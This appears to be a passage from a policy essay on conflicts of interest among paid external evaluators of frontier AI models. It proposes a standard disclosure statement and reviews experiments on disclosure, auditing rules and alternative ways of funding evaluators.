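METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mentions a right to redact non-public information, but no veto. Yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. A reader who knew only Anthropic's powers would probably think the October review was the more restricted of the two.

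METR could reveal this because its terms allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The draft rule would make both practices standard. If the developer still disputed a finding, the evaluator could print the objection beside it.

**Dropped tests.** An evaluator may drop a test because the software failed, because time ran out or because the early results were awkward. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends pre-registration, in which the evaluator records its questions, measures and criteria for success before it sees any results. Publishing this plan might help a developer prepare its model for the tests, so the evaluator could instead leave a dated copy with another organisation. It would then publish only the number of tests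 planned, the number completed and its reasons for dropping the others.

**Model version.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that reports specify the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. The draft disclosure rule also requires the evaluator to state whether the developer released that version.

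The released version is not always the best one to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The evaluator should also explain which changes to the model would make its findings out of date. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues studied explicitly did this.

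### A sample disclosure

The invented evaluator with $5 million in annual revenue might publish the statement below. Its fee and its main client's share of revenue are the same as before, and the other details are new.

> The developer paid us $250,000–$500,000 for this evaluation, plus credits worth $50,000–$100,000. It supplied about 40% of our revenue over the past two years, and rival developers supplied about 20%. No payment depends on our findings, the developer's acceptance of this report or the model's release. Our contract is up for renewal in March. One of our six evaluators worked for the developer last year, and none owns its shares. We tested version 5-b, without safeguards, and the developer released version 5-d. The developer chose the risks we examined and refused us its monitoring logs, so we relied on its account of monitoring without verifying it. We repeated its cyberattack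 tests. We planned twelve tests and dropped two for lack of time. The developer could redact confidential material but could not block publication. It removed one passage, which did not affect our conclusions. A colleague outside the project reviewed the unredacted report.

The revenue share is probably the most informative number here, because the $300,000 fee is only 15% of the $2 million this developer pays the evaluator each year.

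The statement gives a band for the fee and a rounded percentage for the revenue share. Exact fees would make it easier for rival evaluators to undercut each other, and most readers don't need them. But vague words are risky. In the Atheros case, "substantial" meant about 98%. Narrow bands, with an upper limit about twice the lower, are a reasonable compromise.

Rounding to the nearest five percentage points loses little information. A reported share of 40% could be from 37.5% to 42.5%. If a harsh report adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing the client, as in the earlier example, the expected cost is between $375,000 and $425,000 a year. Readers who know the evaluator's total revenue could work out roughly what the developer pays it. This reduces the developer's privacy somewhat, but the rule is meant to show how much the evaluator depends on its client.

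A regulator could hold the exact figures. Kalkar and colleagues report that a California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. That registration system might provide a place to file the figures.

### Where the statement appears and who answers for it

The statement should appear at the front of the evaluator's report and beside the finding in the system card, since many people will read only the card. The card should reproduce the statement unedited, because a developer allowed to edit it could leave out conflicts, as Inovalon did in its proxy statement.

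Facts that apply to many evaluations, such as the evaluator's donors and its staff's shareholdings, can go in a public register like the one *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. The evaluator would update it when something changed and link to it from each report.

The evaluator is responsible for the accuracy of its statement, and the person who led the work should sign it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence from financial auditing that requiring the lead auditor's signature improves results.

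The developer would also have to reproduce the statement in full and list every outside evaluator that began work on the model, including any that withdrew or whose findings it did not publish. Only the developer knows the whole list, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the public sometimes never learns who the evaluators were. The developer would have to do both when it released the model or, if no release was planned, when either it or the evaluator published the findings.

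### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of experts

Disclosing an evaluator's fee, say $300,000, would not let a competitor copy the developer's model. Developers do have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information, and warns that other information could help malicious actors.

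Scope, refused access and redactions are harder to describe. If an evaluator reported that the developer had refused it the records of a particular training run, the report would reveal that the run existed. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

The evaluator could usually avoid this by naming only a category, such as "training records". If even the category were sensitive, the evaluator could follow McCaslin and colleagues' suggestion for dangerous technical details. They suggest that the developer show the details to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and publish that party's statement about them.

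ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, similarly distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public from what they can share with trusted institutions. Its examples of information to withhold are dangerous datasets, attack methods and test questions that developers could train on. These examples do not include pay, and the guidance lists conflicts of interest as part of the minimum that evaluators should disclose.

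Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if people have to rely on opaque judgment. The draft is much less demanding, since it requires evaluators to tell readers when evidence is missing but not to publish the evidence.

Existing contracts are a more immediate obstacle. An evaluator that signed OpenAI's sample terms could not promise to follow the draft, because those terms make the agreement itself confidential. One added sentence would solve this: "Nothing in this agreement prevents the evaluator from publishing its disclosure statement."

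A small evaluator acting alone may be unable to get a developer to accept that sentence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, so a developer could choose an evaluator that did not ask for it. Standard contract terms would help, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the AI Evaluator Forum already recommends some. Standard terms would also make confidentiality clauses less expensive to negotiate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that these clauses can make agreements slower and more expensive to reach.

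Developers have already agreed to some openness. Anthropic let METR disclose that it had made redactions. It has also announced that it will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A developer that is willing to reveal whom it pays should find it easier to reveal roughly how much.

The burden on small evaluators depends on the size of the job. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reporting may be hard for small organisations and for urgent evaluations. If the statement takes three days to prepare at $1,500 a day, it costs $4,500. That is 30% of the fee for a $15,000 job, but 1.5% for a $300,000 engagement, the bottom of the range that *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates for a basic audit.

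The draft therefore allows a short form for engagements worth less than $25,000, including free credits. The short form would cover money, staff ties, the model version and the developer's power over the text. The full form need not be long either. Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1, at roughly 19 pages, with the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which is about one page long.

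The shortage of experts is a strong argument against banning everyone with a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts own shares in AI developers, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls a blanket ban on people with past connections to developers impractical and undesirable.

Anthropic thinks evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* would apply that limit to lead auditors and let other team members own shares if they disclose them. The paper would also let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work, but not lead the audit, where a long waiting period would exclude too many people. The draft is compatible with either approach because it requires disclosure but does not restrict who may take part.

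Some experts may object to publishing details of their finances or careers. Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising and combining information about evaluators' backgrounds, as in the sample's phrase "one of our six evaluators". This gives people much less protection in a team of two, where colleagues and former employers could easily guess who was meant.

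## What disclosure cannot do, and other ways to pay the expert

An evaluator that publishes the sample statement will still get 40% of its revenue from the developer. Disclosure helps only if readers adjust for what they learn or evaluators behave differently because they must disclose. Psychologists and economists have tested both possibilities, mostly in laboratory games where an adviser can earn more by misleading someone.

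### Experiments in which disclosure backfired

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which students guessed the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Each of the 147 students was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then guessed.

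Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were paid on the same terms, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed the conflict to the estimator.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
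| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. The typical gap between the advice and estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, so estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The increases in exaggeration and in error were statistically significant, while the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

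The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only by luck. Even advisers with no conflict underestimated the jars' value, and the inflated advice offset that error. Individual guesses were nevertheless further from the truth.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which its 261 participants could judge better. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,394. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that the people receiving the advice again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

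Two mechanisms could explain the worse advice. An adviser who expects readers to discount a suggestion may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience because the reader has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In a follow-up study described by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

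Later evidence on moral licensing is mixed. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), an analysis of 115 experiments, found moderate evidence for the effect when participants were being watched and moderate evidence against it when they were not. The experiments covered many kinds of behaviour, so they bear only indirectly on conflicts of interest, though an evaluator that signs a public report does have an audience, as the watched participants did.

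After disclosing its conflict of interest, an evaluator may well feel that it has been honest enough and argue less hard for an awkward finding when the developer objects. It is unlikely to invent a number, but readers would find it harder to correct for this weaker resistance than for an inflated guess about a jar of coins.

### The pressure to accept distrusted advice

Disclosure can also affect the person receiving the advice. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired them. In each pair, a chooser picked between two lotteries while an adviser watched. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people had preferred it in an earlier test. Some advisers would win something only if the chooser took lottery B.

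Most of these advisers recommended B. Among choosers who got that recommendation, 53% followed it when they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. The choosers who knew trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and were more uncomfortable about refusing. When the researchers repeated the experiment with larger prizes, the figures were 36% and 82%.

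Choosers were less likely to follow the bad advice when they learned of the conflict privately from the researchers (52%) than when the adviser disclosed it in person (84%). Letting people decide in private, or change their minds later, also reduced the pressure to follow the advice.

Shareholders reading a proxy statement and people reading a system card are close to that more favourable situation, because they never meet the expert and can decide alone. Directors are not, because they hear the bank's opinion in the boardroom, and a director who votes against the merger may cost the bankers in the room most of their fee. The experiments suggest that a board should read its bank's disclosures before the meeting and discuss the opinion after the bankers have left.

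### When disclosure helps

Other researchers have not found this harm. Ismayilov and Potters's *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013) found that advisers deceived people equally often with and without disclosure, and that advisers who disclosed their interests did not consider deception more acceptable. Disclosure also didn't change how much people mistrusted the advice.

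The most encouraging results come from experiments in which advisers could refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. Their advisees saw only nine dots and had to estimate how many were filled in across the whole grid. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising the average overstatement from 29 dots to 92.

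Sah and Loewenstein then let a new group of advisers choose between being paid $5 if the estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average overstatement in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Estimates within 10 dots of the truth | 14% | 35% |

Most of the advisers who refused the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons, and refusing cost them money on average. In another experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, as long as people learned when their adviser had chosen not to disclose.

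An evaluator can refuse some conflicts more easily than others. It can turn down a bonus for early delivery, or keep staff who own shares in the developer off the project, but it can't easily turn down a client that supplies 40% of its revenue. A disclosure rule would therefore help most if evaluators knew about it before they negotiated their contracts. Epoch agreed to its FrontierMath terms without expecting to have to explain them publicly straight away, and it might have bargained harder if it had.

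Small changes in wording may also help. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, tested the idea that people take a disclosure as a sign of honesty. Participants discounted the advice more when the adviser also stated that the law required the disclosure. The sample statement could therefore mention the rule that requires it.

Loewenstein and colleagues also reviewed studies in which people could punish biased advisers or learn from many rounds of feedback. Both options seemed to help, but the reviewers doubted that either was practical where bias is hard to identify. A second opinion from an adviser without a conflict helped only when people knew which adviser had the conflict and which did not, the biased advice was obviously biased, and both opinions arrived together. Readers of a system card rarely get two evaluations of the same claim side by side.

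Competition can help if it gives advisers a reason to protect their reputations. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for the people they advise. But AI evaluators mostly compete for developers, not for the readers of their reports, so a reputation for being accommodating could win them work.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure are unrealistic because they make the adviser's deliberate lying too obvious. This objection applies strongly to evaluators because, if METR or Apollo Research were biased, the bias would probably come from a scoring rule or a narrow scope, and the people responsible might not notice it. A reader who knew about the fee would still not know which results to doubt or how much to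 doubt them.

In 2021 Rose, Sah and colleagues reported a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic in which disclosure did no harm but had little effect on patients. Letters sent before an appointment told patients that their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth at least $20,000. The letters made patients better informed but did not change their trust in the doctor or lead them to cancel more appointments. Finding another doctor is hard for someone who is ill, and people who rely on a system card have even less choice because they cannot order a different evaluation.

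### Rules on the pay itself

Several countries go further than FINRA and restrict what certain experts can earn from the outcome.

In Canada, the issue became critical with ExxonMobil's 2016 offer for InterOil, an oil and gas company incorporated in Yukon. InterOil's main asset was a share of a gas field in Papua New Guinea, and part of the price depended on how much gas the field turned out to hold, up to a cap. Morgan Stanley gave a fairness opinion and stood to earn a success fee. More than 80% of the votes cast were in favour of the deal.

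Many Canadian mergers also need a judge to find them fair and reasonable. InterOil's founder, Phil Mulacek, opposed the deal in court, and in November 2016 the Yukon Court of Appeal refused to approve it. The court criticised the success fee and the lack of analysis in Morgan Stanley's letter. It doubted that shareholders had been able to make an informed choice, so their large majority vote for the deal was not enough for approval.

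The companies raised the cap on the gas payment, and InterOil obtained a longer report from another bank, BMO, for a flat fee. Shareholders approved the new terms by an even larger majority. The trial judge approved the deal in February 2017 and wrote that a flat-fee opinion should be the minimum standard for such transactions. His view was influential, but it did not bind courts in the larger provinces, where most Canadian companies incorporate.

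Securities regulators in five provinces took a milder position that July in Multilateral Staff Notice 61-302, which concerns deals with a serious conflict of interest. They let the board decide whether it needed a fairness opinion and how to pay for one. If the board obtained an opinion, they expected the company to disclose how it paid the adviser, including whether the fee depended on the deal's success, and to explain how the directors had taken this into account. FINRA's Rule 5150 does not require such an explanation. The practice would transfer well to AI, because a developer could explain in its system card why it trusted an evaluator that depended on the developer for income.

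Canadian rules are stricter about formal valuations, which some buyouts by insiders require. A valuer does not count as independent if its pay depends on its conclusion or on the outcome of the deal.

The independent experts who report on certain Australian takeovers work under similar limits. In its guidance, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission treats a success fee as incompatible with independence. The company being bought still chooses and pays the expert, so the commission also warns against "opinion shopping", in which a company approaches several experts and hires the one whose opinion suits it best. If the company obtains two or more reports that would meet the legal requirement, it must send shareholders all of them. The draft rule's list of every outside evaluator that began work on a model has much the same purpose.

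The UK's Takeover Code requires the board of a company receiving an offer to get "competent independent advice" on it and to tell shareholders the substance of that advice. The Code does not ban success fees in general, but it warns that some fees will disqualify an adviser, such as a fee the company owes only if a hostile bid fails. A bank with that fee would have a reason to call every hostile offer too low. Companies must also publish estimates of what they will pay their advisers.

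The strictest of these rules covers the accountants who audit listed US companies. Under the SEC's independence rules, they may not provide any service to an audit client, including tax advice, for a contingent fee, meaning one that depends on a particular finding or result. An auditor paid a success fee, as bankers usually are, would therefore lose its independent status.

The ban did not keep Arthur Andersen from depending on Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress added other protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors, instead of managers, now hires the auditor and sets its pay. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors' work. But the company still chooses its auditor and can replace one it finds too difficult.

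### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a large field experiment that took the choice of auditor away from the client. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured their air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could fine or close a factory that broke the limits.

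The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool.
- They fixed the fee in advance, at a level high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards.
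- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Many audit firms worked in both groups, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so differences in honesty between firms don't fully explain the false reports.

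The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for the whole scheme.

Random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements all began together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but its effect can't be separated from the effect of the auditors having had their work checked for a year.

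The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random no longer has to please the factory, but without repeat measurements it could save money by inventing the readings. If engineers repeated the measurements but factories still chose their auditors, factories could look for ones willing to risk being caught. And an honest auditor on a very low fee might not be able to afford the work. The Gujarat results are therefore not evidence that copying only the central pool would succeed.

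The hypothetical evaluator in the earlier example expected to lose $400,000 a year by writing a harsh report. Under random assignment, the developer could not drop the evaluator for being harsh, so that expected loss would fall to zero. But the developer might still control early access and free credits, so a fund would have to secure those too.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney on the same day should get similar readings, but METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating. A second evaluator could confirm that METR had run the tests and counted the results correctly, but not which scoring rule was right. Repeat checks would work best for narrow tests with written procedures. A bonus for accuracy would be risky for other tests.

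Gujarat also had a regulator that could act on an honest report. If nobody can delay a model's release, a more truthful evaluation may change the system card without making the model any safer.

### Who could pay AI evaluators

Several proposals would change who hires AI evaluators, who pays them, or both. Each of them removes or weakens one conflict and creates another.

| Model | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | New conflict |
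|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Developers, by agreement | The fund needs to keep its contributors |
| Compulsory levy | A committee of the fund | Developers, by law | Evaluators need to please the committee |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer cares mostly about losses it covers |
| Regulator | The regulator, or the developer with its consent | Taxpayers or the developer | The government may have its own reasons to want a model released or criticised |
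| Cap on revenue from one client | The developer | The developer | The evaluator needs the goodwill of several developers |
| Donations | The evaluator, if the developer grants access | Donors | Donors' concerns influence what the evaluator studies |

In 2025, Tech Policy Press published a plan for developers to pay voluntarily into a shared AI Assessment Fund. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by the plan's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

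The sums are large for such a small field. At $300,000 for a basic audit, $10 million would pay for 33. But the companies could stop contributing. If five developers paid equal shares and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers would know this when they chose the next assessor. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money.

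A trust can protect money that a company has already paid. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta for further contributions.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy, like the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposes on listed companies to fund the PCAOB. A separate fund administrator would collect the fees, and a committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would assign the evaluations. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

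Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. The committee would first check their expertise, staffing and security, and compare prices only among the bids that passed. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose a replacement. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, and could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

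The proposal includes a protected reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block. This makes it closer to the Gujarat package than a simple pool would be. The main difference from Gujarat is how it assigns the work. The committee could rotate qualified evaluators or choose between competing bids. Bidding would give evaluators a reason to learn what committee members liked, and if the committee preferred cautious reports, evaluators might write them regardless of what they found. Random assignment among the qualified bidders would reduce this problem, but it would not spread the work much if there were only two or three of them.

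An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to know how likely they are, so *Frontier AI Auditing* calls insurers natural clients for auditors and argues that their payment models deserve particular attention. The paper compares the present arrangement to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when reviewers competing for clients had an incentive to approve whatever those clients wanted.

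An insurer has little financial reason to care about accuracy for losses above its policy limit. Suppose a policy pays out at most $50 million and an AI system causes $5 billion in damage. The insurer bears 1% of the loss, so it has little reason to pay for a long search for that kind of failure. It would do better to spend its money looking for smaller, more common problems that lead to claims. Tech Policy Press adds that AI risks are hard to insure because they could affect many customers at once, and that insurance would need clear liability laws.

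*Frontier AI Auditing* also mentions payment by businesses, such as hospitals, that use AI in high-stakes work. They would want to know whether a model was reliable enough for their own purposes, but would have less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help someone else build a weapon.

**Regulators.** A government can do the evaluation itself, pay someone else to do it, or make the developer pay for it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to be reviewed by a "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues explain that either the regulator or the bank appoints the reviewer, and the bank pays in both cases. Appointment by the regulator would suit AI better, because the developer would pay for the evaluation without choosing the evaluator.

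In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note that government institutes that design evaluations themselves are independent of the companies and can use classified information, which matters for tests involving weapons. But these institutes are expensive and do little to help private evaluators develop. Contracts with outside experts bring in more skills but take time to coordinate.

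A government isn't neutral either. It may want its own country's developers to lead, or plan to use their models in its armed forces. A new administration could cut an institute's budget or change what the institute looks for. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators might need protection from political shifts and from government salary caps.

**Caps on revenue.** A cap on the share of revenue from any one client limits how much the evaluator loses if that client leaves, but the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator. An evaluator that worked only for developers and earned the same amount from each would need ten clients to meet a 10% cap and seven to meet a 15% cap, but only a few companies build the most capable models.

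A cap also does little to protect an evaluator that gets a reputation for harshness. An evaluator that earned 10% of its income from each of five developers could lose half its income if one critical report made all five wary of hiring it.

**Donations.** Donations let METR and AVERI work without fees from developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats a philanthropic grant as money under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. It treats free credits from a developer as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the developer can end them. The distinction is useful but holds only until the grant runs out, and an evaluator that hopes for a renewal still has future funding to protect.

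Donors may also care about some risks more than others. A foundation worried about engineered viruses might pay for a dozen biology evaluations while nobody tests whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. And a donor cannot make a developer open its systems, so the developer can still block any evaluation that needs private access.

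In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and his co-authors call for more research rather than recommending any single arrangement. They write that there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and that it remains unclear which would be best for advanced AI.

That research could use a smaller version of the Gujarat experiment. There are far too few leading developers to repeat a study of 473 factories, but a fund could randomly select some of the tests a developer had already commissioned and pay a second evaluator, one the developer had not chosen, to rerun them on the same version of the model. If the developers' chosen evaluators regularly reported milder results, the difference would be a first measure of how much the choice of evaluator matters.
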